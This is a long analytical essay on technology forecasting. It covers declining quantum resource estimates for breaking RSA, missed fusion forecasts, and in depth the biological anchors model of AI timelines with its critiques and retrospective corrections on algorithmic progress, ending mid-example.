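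Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, collected the earlier estimates. One from 2012, by Austin Fowler and colleagues, was a billion physical qubits running for about a day. Gidney and Ekerå's own estimate was 20 million qubits running for eight hours. Most of the reduction came from more efficient multiplication, which takes up nearly all of the computer's time. They used small tables of precomputed results to merge several multiplications into one, and a variant of Shor's algorithm that requires fewer multiplications. This also let them use far fewer "factories", the areas of the machine that prepare special quantum states for the most resource-intensive operations.

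*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the number of noisy qubits needed to 897,864, which Gidney rounds up to a million. He credits the reduction to three ideas.

1. *Arithmetic with remainders.* Specialists had widely assumed that arithmetic on a 2,048-bit number needs at least 2,048 logical qubits. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way round this. Their algorithm works out the remainders after division by many small primes, and adds them into a short, approximate total. Gidney's version needs about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with the roughly 6,200 of the 2019 design.
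2. *Denser storage.* Most of the logical qubits are idle at any moment. An extra layer of error checking lets the machine store an idle one in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352.
3. *Smaller factories.* A cheaper way of preparing the special states, called magic state cultivation, shrinks the area they take up.

The new design is also much slower. The 2019 machine would use 20 million qubits for roughly a third of a day, or about 5.9 million qubit-days. The 2025 machine would use 900,000 qubits for five days, or about 4.5 million qubit-days. The number of qubits fell by a factor of more than 20, but the total work, measured in qubit-days, fell by only a quarter.

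Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits needed to break RSA tenfold again without changing his assumptions about the hardware, but he didn't use this to forecast how long RSA would stay safe. He cited a saying among cryptographers, "attacks always get better", and supported a proposal to phase out vulnerable systems after 2030 and ban them after 2035.

Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimated the requirement at under 100,000 qubits running for a month, at the same error rate. Gidney had assumed a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. The Pinnacle design uses quantum LDPC codes, error-correcting codes that fit more logical qubits into the same hardware but require links between distant qubits, which are harder to build. This time the total work also fell, since with a million qubits the Pinnacle design would take eight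 hours, compared with Gidney's five days.

Other estimates from 2026 are lower still because they assume different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses individual atoms as qubits. With 26,000 of them, it would take a few days to break elliptic-curve encryption, an alternative to RSA with much shorter keys, and ten to a hundred times longer to break RSA-2048. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses qubits built so that one of the two kinds of error is very rare. It estimates that 22,593 of them would need 3.14 days, assuming a 0.05% probability of the other kind of error. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that the dense codes take 30 to 100 milliseconds to decode, which slows the whole computation, so it recommends a larger machine as a better balance.

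| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | 1 billion | About a day | – |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Fewer and cheaper multiplications |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Remainder arithmetic, denser storage, smaller factories |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Dense codes with long-distance links |
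| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits with one rare kind of error |

From 2012 to 2025, on broadly similar hardware assumptions, the number of qubits needed halved about every 15 months. The steeper fall in 2026 reflects both better algorithms and more demanding hardware, so fitting one trend line to the whole table would be a mistake. Other resource requirements have fallen too. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a search guided by language models that cut the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, from 2.7 billion in the 2019 design to under a billion.

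All of these reductions are theoretical, because nobody has built a quantum computer that could factor a number of this size. According to the paper on atomic qubits, the most advanced processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits. The case shows that an estimate of the resources needed, based on known methods, can fall a thousandfold in 13 years, but it can't yet show that anyone was wrong about when such a computer would be built.

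Published estimates may also start to lag behind what specialists know. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) cut the estimated number of qubits needed for an attack on elliptic-curve encryption by a factor of nearly twenty, to under half a million. They withheld the quantum circuits because they think it is prudent to stop publishing the details of better attacks, and instead published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist.

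### Fusion, which outlasted its forecasts

Fusion power would generate electricity from the energy released when light atomic nuclei join. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. More than 70 years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

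In 1976 the US government's energy research agency drew up a more careful plan. It set out several levels of funding and projected a demonstration reactor in 1990 at the highest level, in 2005 at a moderate one, and never at the lowest. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but it did not provide the money, and American spending on fusion later fell below even the plan's lowest level. The 1976 dates depended on funding that never came, so we can learn little from them about whether the engineers had judged the physics correctly. Bhabha attached no such condition to his forecast, so it was wrong.

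Better methods for fusion did arrive during the wait. In the late 1960s Soviet physicists showed that the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, held hot gas much better than rival designs. The usual measure of progress multiplies the gas's density, its temperature and how long it keeps its heat. In magnetic machines this measure rose by a factor of thousands between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, then hardly moved for two decades. An envelope curve drawn in 1997 would have shown the steep rise, and extending it would have greatly overestimated the progress that followed.

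The measure also leaves out much of what a power station needs. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light. In 2016 the managers of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, planned to begin using full fusion fuel in 2035, and in 2024 they moved the date to 2039. ITER is an attempt to carry out a known method, so its delay is an example of a known-method estimate that was too short.

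### How much do four cases prove?

People who write about forecasting retell Newcomb's story because he was wrong. If experts dismiss a hundred ideas and five succeed, writers will cover those five and rarely mention the other 95, so readers will come away thinking that experts are usually wrong to dismiss ideas.

Newcomb's 1901 article includes some of the missing cases, in which a skeptic was right. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and Newcomb thought this as absurd as blowing up the water in New York Harbor to raise the tide. He was right, though he is rarely quoted on it. He also objected to the argument "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", because it is weak support for a wonder that people have long sought and never found. The objection is sound, even though he applied it to flight two years before the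 Wrights succeeded.

A fairer test would start with a list of technologies and then look for surprises in their histories. The research group AI Impacts tried something close to this. Katja Grace's 2020 summary, *Discontinuous progress in history*, covers 37 technological trends. The group measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten events that each represented more than a century of progress and held up under different readings of the data, including the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, the first nuclear weapons and the superconducting material that chemists made in 1987. It counted another 53 events that were smaller or less certain.

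Even this sample is biased towards surprises, because the researchers looked at many of the trends after somebody had suggested a jump in them. The true share of technologies with a century-sized jump is therefore probably lower than in the sample. A large jump also doesn't always mean a new method. The George Washington Bridge of 1931, which is on the list, nearly doubled the record span with a familiar kind of suspension bridge.

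A new method does not always cause a jump, either. Accelerator builders changed their methods repeatedly, but the highest energy on Livingston's chart rose at a fairly even rate because each new type of machine took over at roughly the point where the last was levelling off. A forecaster who counted only jumps would miss most of those changes, even though the record would have stalled at about a million volts without them.

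## How is the known-method estimate made for AI?

Fermi priced his accelerator based on the magnets available in 1954, and a forecaster can treat advanced AI the same way by asking what it would take to build it with today's training methods. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* by Ajeya Cotra (2020), then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI model and when somebody will be able to afford it. By transformative AI (TAI), Cotra means AI that makes the economy grow at roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. This isn't quite the same as general AI, but she expects it to require either AI that can replace people in a wide range of jobs or something like an automated scientist.

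Nobody has trained such a model, so nobody can measure how much compute the training needs. *Grokking Bioanchors*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes Cotra as treating the human brain as a proof of concept and asking how much compute went into "training" it. There are several ways to answer this, and she calls the answers *biological anchors*.

Her forecast combines four inputs: the compute a transformative model would need with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement, the price of compute, and how much the largest project will spend. The forecast date is the first year when that spending can buy the required compute. This is the improving version of a known-method estimate.

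### How much compute would 2020 methods need?

Cotra's main anchors use this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. H is the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model with P parameters needs. Cotra puts α at about 0.8, based on existing models, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

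For example, she considers a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes that it would be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations per second, and that each example lasts an hour. With K at 1,700, the model would need about 65 billion examples and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so Cotra wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

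For a transformative model, Cotra starts from the human brain, which she estimates performs about 10^15 operations per second. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, notes that an AI might need less than this, because human designers can do better than blind chance, or more, because many biological processes are still far beyond human technology. Cotra settles on ten times the brain's figure and about 300 trillion parameters. If each example lasts a year, the formula gives about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. The largest training runs at the time had used about 10^23 FLOP.

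Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, which she thought could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. A model that answers customer service calls could learn from short examples, because a good reply depends mostly on what the customer has just said. But she expected a transformative model to need the human ability to pick up new skills quickly. Evolution presumably produced that ability by selecting among animals over whole generations, so training a model to have it might take examples that last months or years.

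There are ways around this. Adults praise children for doing homework without waiting to see how the children's careers turn out, and human trainers could similarly reward a model for behaviour whose benefits come much later. A model may also need only a few long examples if most of the difficulty lies in short tasks. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts 20 minutes.

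Seemingly modest assumptions about the mix of tasks can change the estimate enormously. Suppose a fixed share of the training data goes to one-second tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to ten-second tasks, and so on up to about 32 years. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. Lowering the share to 20% raises the horizon to 4.4 years and multiplies the training compute by about 150,000.

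### The six anchors

Cotra dealt with this uncertainty by splitting the formula into three anchors with different horizons. She added three more anchors and weighted each of the six by her probability that it best describes the minimum compute required.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, multiplied by about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
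| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of around half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, examples of several years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of around nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of around a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
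| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Each median is the middle of a very wide range. The weights put the middle of the combined distribution near the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra considered most likely.

A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 operations. Cotra's lifetime anchor multiplies this by about 1,000, because AI models already needed far more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra still doubted this anchor, because it implied that a large company could already have trained a transformative model for $30 million to $1 billion. She ruled out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP and gave less probability to those between 10^23 and 10^27, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

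The genome anchor failed a similar test. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, roughly 750 megabytes. If that were the right number of parameters, the model that learns video games would have cost only a few million dollars to train. Several groups had tried to build models that learn this way, and none had come close, which Cotra took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, the total is 10^25 operations per second. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this comes to 10^41 operations. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) gives the figure as 10^45, ten thousand times too high.

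Cotra thought there was a 10% chance that even this much compute would not be enough with 2020 methods. She could see a case for 25% but not for 50%. One of her reasons for not going higher was DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, which she reckoned was equivalent to less than a second of evolution, yet it could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. In the 10% case, her calculation assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

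### From compute to dates

Cotra expected a project to spend about $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she projected that spending would then double every two years until 2040, after which it would grow more slowly and level off at 1% of GDP. The model also assumes that the price of compute halves every two and a half years.

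For most of the anchors, better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years. For the two anchors with the lowest requirements, progress is a little slower and stops after a total improvement of about 100 times. Cotra admitted that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other input. She based her rates mainly on a single study of image recognition, then lowered them because she thought progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress towards transformative AI.

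With these inputs, the model gives a 10% chance that somebody can afford the necessary compute by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a nearly 80% chance by 2100. Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" when she published the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) rounds the original result to a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, which she says was roughly her overall view at the time.

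These dates are when developers could afford the compute, which may not be when transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, quotes Cotra's explanation of the difference in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. She thought the model would overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because developers might have the compute but lack the data, the testing or the regulators' approval. She thought it would underestimate the chance of transformative AI by about 2075, because people would probably have found an entirely different route by then.

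In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, revised the model to include the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's version is still a known-method estimate, but in it the known methods improve faster as AI systems do more of the work of improving them.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach. He argues in a dialogue with imaginary opponents, one of whom speaks for Open Philanthropy. In his view, the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. He thinks forecasters can plot the first but know almost nothing about the other two.

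Yudkowsky thinks the brain's computation is no better a guide to what AGI will need than the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive in the year when computers can first draw 20 watts. Karnofsky replies that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more of them, and if machines had matched insects' abilities while using roughly as much power as an insect. He thinks compute does have this sort of relationship with ability. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show that the relationship will continue up to human ability.

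A more serious objection is that if AGI comes as late as 2040, it will probably come by "some route that you don't know how to take", as Yudkowsky puts it. Researchers look for the cheapest approach they can find, rather than keeping to one for 30 years while it slowly gets cheaper. Yudkowsky imagines somebody in 1960 with unlimited computing power but only the knowledge of the day, whose quickest way to AGI might have been to rerun evolution. By 2021 that person could have used *gradient descent*, which trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky estimates that this reduced the computing power required by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expects later discoveries to reduce it further.

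If Yudkowsky is right, an estimate based on the current method is predictably too high. The Open Philanthropy character replies that the model already allows for better algorithms. Yudkowsky answers that steadily halving the compute required does not capture a change of method, and points to past AI systems that he thinks such a rate could not explain.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the assumed method would work at all. He mostly expected the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a human brain, to level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he would expect of a GPT-4. That now looks too pessimistic about the general approach, since Alexander finds that the regular relationship between scale and performance has mostly held. But developers have also added techniques that the original design lacked, so nobody has run exactly the experiment Yudkowsky described.

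### Can an estimate be too high without being an upper bound?

The Open Philanthropy character points out that the two objections conflict. A known-method date is an upper bound only if the method works. If the method might not work, it is hard to see how the date can be predictably too late.

Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and replaces his claim with two separate ones. The first is that the biological estimate gives very little information about when AGI will arrive. The second is that his own understanding of AI leads him to expect it sooner than Open Philanthropy does.

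The arithmetic from the 60-year example shows why he needs the second claim. Suppose the known route would take exactly 30 years if it works, and new routes arrive at a constant rate. If that rate is 0.03 per year, the median wait is 23 years, whether or not the known route works. If the rate is 0.01 per year and the known route has an even chance of working, the median is exactly 30 years. If the known route has only a one-in-four chance of working, the median rises to about 41 years.

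Doubts about the known method can therefore only make the estimated date later. To argue for an earlier date, Yudkowsky needs evidence that a new method will arrive soon, but he admits he can say much less about when the next paradigm will come than about whether a better one exists.

### Bounds instead of a best guess

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method. He thinks transformative AI almost certainly won't come from one enormous training run of the kind she describes. He expects narrower systems to take over more and more tasks, bringing in money and data that help developers build broader ones. He also accepts that the model treats compute as the only major obstacle, which it probably isn't.

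He values the exercise because it makes some views hard to defend. By 2060, he argues, somebody should be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and researchers will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. On most subjects he would put the probability at 60 to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% here because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

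| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

Cotra makes a version of this argument in the report itself, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes. She reasons that once people can afford one particular route, somebody will plausibly have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one, which should make her probabilities too low. But she saw other distortions that made them too high, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong to suggest that she had ignored other routes, although he may well have been right that she gave them too little weight.

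Karnofsky and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether the known method would work. Karnofsky doesn't think the exact GPT design would be enough, but he thinks something not too far from it probably would be, given decades of further innovation and vast amounts of compute. That judgment about deep learning supports his bound at least as much as the biological figures do.

The bound gives no reason to doubt people who expect AI sooner, because they may have in mind a method that needs fewer resources. Karnofsky acknowledges this and says his case against shorter timelines rests mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them. His 50% ceiling for 2036 therefore has much weaker support than his floor for 2060, and it has also held up less well. Alexander describes current forecasts as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expect present methods to fail.

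### Would rerunning evolution really be enough?

The evolution anchor looks like the safest upper bound, because evolution did produce human intelligence. Karnofsky sees good reason to believe that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. By his account, even this anchor alone implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. Yudkowsky accepted that evolution's method used a lot of computation, but he thought the method was so wasteful that the figure was useless for forecasting a date.

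A commenter on Karnofsky's reply also objected that a full simulation of evolution would give an upper bound only if it included every detail that mattered. Nobody knows which details those are, the commenter argued, so the true figure could be vastly larger than 10^41. Karnofsky replied that the comparison needn't be exact to be informative, and that a difference between two processes doesn't show that the second needs more compute.

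Cotra's figure covers only the computation in animals' nervous systems. It leaves out their bodies, their food, the weather and everything else that decided which of them survived. Suppose a simulation used the same amount of computation, 10^25 operations per second, for the rest of the world. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get about 2 × 10^10 operations per second. That might be enough for a world like a video game's, but it would be far too little if the chemistry of each cell mattered. Cotra notes that simulating the DNA of early animals might take more compute than simulating their few neurons.

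Evolution may also have produced human-level intelligence by luck. We know it happened once, but any species able to ask how likely this was must live on a planet where it happened. We therefore can't infer from this one success how many reruns with the same amount of compute would succeed.

Cotra also gave reasons why the figure may be too high. Natural populations were probably much larger than they needed to be, because food and space determined their size, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Engineers could use smaller populations and select directly for the abilities they want. This could greatly reduce the computation needed, but nobody has shown that the reduction outweighs what the figure leaves out, so the evolution anchor is a plausible but unproven upper bound.

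Less ambitious training runs also need suitable data and training environments, and another commenter argued that a lack of these could be a bigger obstacle than compute. GPT-3 could learn from an enormous supply of existing text, but there may be no comparable supply for the hardest tasks. A third commenter replied that money would solve most of this, since a company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion employing 2,000 professionals for five years to produce data and build environments.

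Cotra defined her 10% for "none of these" on the assumption that the necessary data and environments would be available, so it doesn't cover any of the risk, although this third commenter also suggested that it covered part. Anyone who considers data a serious obstacle should therefore expect later dates than her model gives.

### What did the forecast get wrong?

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's version of the model, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of what AI companies would do next. Alexander finds that most of the results apply to Cotra's version too. Both forecasters came fairly close on how quickly spending would grow and compute would get cheaper. But they ignored that companies would run each training job for longer, which also increases the compute used.

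The biggest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch's figure was 3.0. Epoch put the growth in physical compute at 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew 10.7-fold a year. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year.

The time needed to reach a compute requirement depends heavily on these growth rates. For example, the largest training runs in 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, roughly twelve orders of magnitude less than a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, which is near the middle of Cotra's range. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years. This would take about 22 years with physical compute alone growing 3.6-fold a year, or about 12 years with effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year.

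The table separates the two errors. The 2.8 comes from dividing the expected 3.6 by 1.3, and all the figures are rounded.

| Assumption | Physical compute, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Expected rates, according to Alexander | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
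| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | About 8 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting the algorithms alone removes most of the error, as Alexander says. But 22 years from 2020 is 2042, a decade before Cotra's median, so she can't have used 3.6-fold growth throughout. Her rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold, which gives a date around 2050. The gap between her long-run assumptions and recent growth is therefore larger than in Alexander's comparison.

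When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's fuller model, the resulting estimate for AGI was 2030. That date depends on recent growth continuing. In the 12-year example, physical compute alone has to increase about three-million-fold, which would require extraordinary spending. Crox's correction supports the claim that the old inputs were too low much better than it supports the 2030 date.

The choice of anchors mattered less than critics expected. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about two years if growth is 3.6-fold a year, and by about one year if it is 10.7-fold. An error in the growth rate affects every year of the forecast.

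The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model rested on one or two guesses, and mentioned in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress came from a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as the efficiency of algorithms. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he estimated that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. With a range of growth rates, Cotra's model would have given early dates more probability, even with the same central guesses.

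Alexander concludes that a paradigm shift isn't needed to explain the forecast's error. Developers have mostly kept training larger models on more data, and the forecasting model gives early dates when its growth rates are corrected. The main candidate for a new method is *test-time compute*, letting an AI model do more computation while it works on an answer. Around 2024, it made the length of tasks that AI systems can complete grow faster. Alexander considers this change too small to explain the error or to count as the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind.

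He still gives Yudkowsky credit for expecting AGI before 2050. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime, and so far events have favoured deep learning. But nobody has built AGI, so nobody knows whether 10^35 FLOP was near the right target, or whether the current approach will produce AGI without a new idea.

Alexander's conclusion also depends on what counts as a new method. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency combines many changes to how developers design and train models, and another forecaster could call some of those changes breakthroughs.

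## Can a steady rate of algorithmic progress stand in for future breakthroughs?

Cotra's model allows for future inventions through its rate of algorithmic progress. Whether this is enough depends on how researchers measure the rate and whether this approach would have worked for past breakthroughs.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by recording how much compute each later method needs to match a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI, is the image-recognition study that Cotra's rate draws on. It used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, as the fixed level. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test photographs.

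AlexNet went through its training photographs 90 times, at 0.77 billion operations per photograph. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, reached the same accuracy after four passes at 0.39 billion operations per photograph. Both used the same 1.28 million photographs, so EfficientNet-b0 took about 44 times less computation to train (90 × 0.77 ÷ (4 × 0.39)). The computation needed therefore halved roughly every 16 months over seven years. Hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved about 11-fold in the same period.

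The result is sensitive to small choices. If Hernandez and Brown had stopped training AlexNet after 62 passes, when it had 99.6% of its final accuracy, they would have found a 30-fold saving in compute. Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute.

This method also can't measure efficiency gains made before some system first reaches the target. AlexNet did what no earlier system had done, and the 44-fold figure leaves out whatever compute it saved compared with scaling up earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown think new capabilities might represent efficiency gains of 100 times or more, so they expect their figure to be an underestimate, possibly a large one.

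### Yudkowsky's test

If better algorithms simply divide the compute requirement by a steady factor, the same factor should work backwards. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky tries this with Cotra's rate, a halving every two to three years, and gets two predictions about the past:

- Somebody could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, without the transformer or any later technique, using only about twice the compute.
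- Somebody could have built a program that played Go at a professional level with the methods of 2006, using 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional in 2016.

He clearly believes neither. In his account, the methods of 2006 could not make good use of extra compute. Wider neural networks helped little, and deeper ones did not work. The winning entry for the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the answers of 107 separate models. Nobody then knew how to get a much better result from a lot more compute, which is why the team didn't train one larger model, as an engineer today would expect.

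If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C ÷ f, the multiplier f is the new method's gain. If the old method levels off below that level, no amount of compute is enough for it to get there, so f has no finite value.

In Hernandez and Brown's data, VGG-11, a network from 2014, needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so by that measure it was worse. But VGG-11 eventually reached about 87%, while their AlexNet levelled off at 79%. That AlexNet would not reach 85% however long anyone trained it, so VGG-11 has no finite compute multiplier over it at that target. Someone could enlarge AlexNet, but the multiplier would then depend on how well the larger version worked.

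A finite multiplier can also be too large to be useful. In principle, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, but this would take astronomically more compute than AlphaGo used. DQN, a 2013 DeepMind method that learned to play Atari games, offers a less extreme comparison. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling DQN up to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute, or more. This is a guess, since nobody has tried it. But DQN was also seven years newer than the methods in Yudkowsky's test, so a factor of 8 to 16 from a 2006 starting point is very hard to believe.

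### LSTMs and transformers

The evidence on GPT-2 is better. Before the transformer, many of the best language models were *LSTMs* (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on the same web text, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters.

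They measured each model's *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts text better. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is training compute. This small difference in exponents means that halving the remaining loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM.

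The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with two other estimates. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, estimates the gain from switching to transformers at 60 times, and Sanderson and colleagues (2025) put it at 20 to 50 times for runs of about 10^19 FLOP.

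Yudkowsky was therefore right that twice the compute would not have been enough. Even a threefold improvement each year, far above Cotra's rate, gives only a ninefold gain between 2017 and 2019. But LSTMs kept improving with more compute as far as the team tested them, so some finite multiple of the compute would probably have been enough. That multiple may still understate the practical difficulty, because it counts only operations. An LSTM reads one word after another, so engineers can't easily spread its training over many chips.

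Gundlach and colleagues also estimate what made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their total is 3,360 times.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | Hardly |

Since these factors multiply, it is fair to divide the credit by their logarithms. On that basis, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress, or 88% together with the better balance.

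In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. For ten times the compute, their formula gives 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. This better balance did not involve a new kind of model, and at large scales it helped more as training runs grew, because the old advice became increasingly inefficient.

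Most other refinements each gave a gain of less than 2x, and they gave less together than their separate gains implied. The separate gains from four changes made to the transformer after 2017 multiply to 3.55x, but the four together gave only 1.33x. Multiplying published gains will therefore overestimate the total.

The totals are uncertain. They extrapolate from experiments on tiny models to runs of about 10^22 FLOP, several orders of magnitude beyond anything the team trained. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be from 485 to 35,860 times. An earlier version of the paper put it above 20,000 times at a somewhat larger scale. Some older studies found that changing a model's design hardly affects how fast it improves with compute, although one of them, on speech recognition, also found that transformers improve faster. The finding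 that a few changes account for most of the gain is more reliable than any of the totals, because it held under every variation of the exponents that the team tried.

### A gain of 2 times that becomes 50

An example shows how scale-dependent gains affect a measured trend. Suppose a new training method multiplies effective compute by 2 in a run of 10^18 FLOP and by 50 in a run of 10^24 FLOP, with the gain rising smoothly in between. Suppose also that the largest runs grow about fourfold a year, close to the historical rate, and so about a million-fold in ten years.

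| Year | Largest run with the new method (FLOP) | Gain over the old method | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 2 times | 2 × 10^18 |
| 5 | 10^21 | 10 times | 10^22 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 50 times | 5 × 10^25 |

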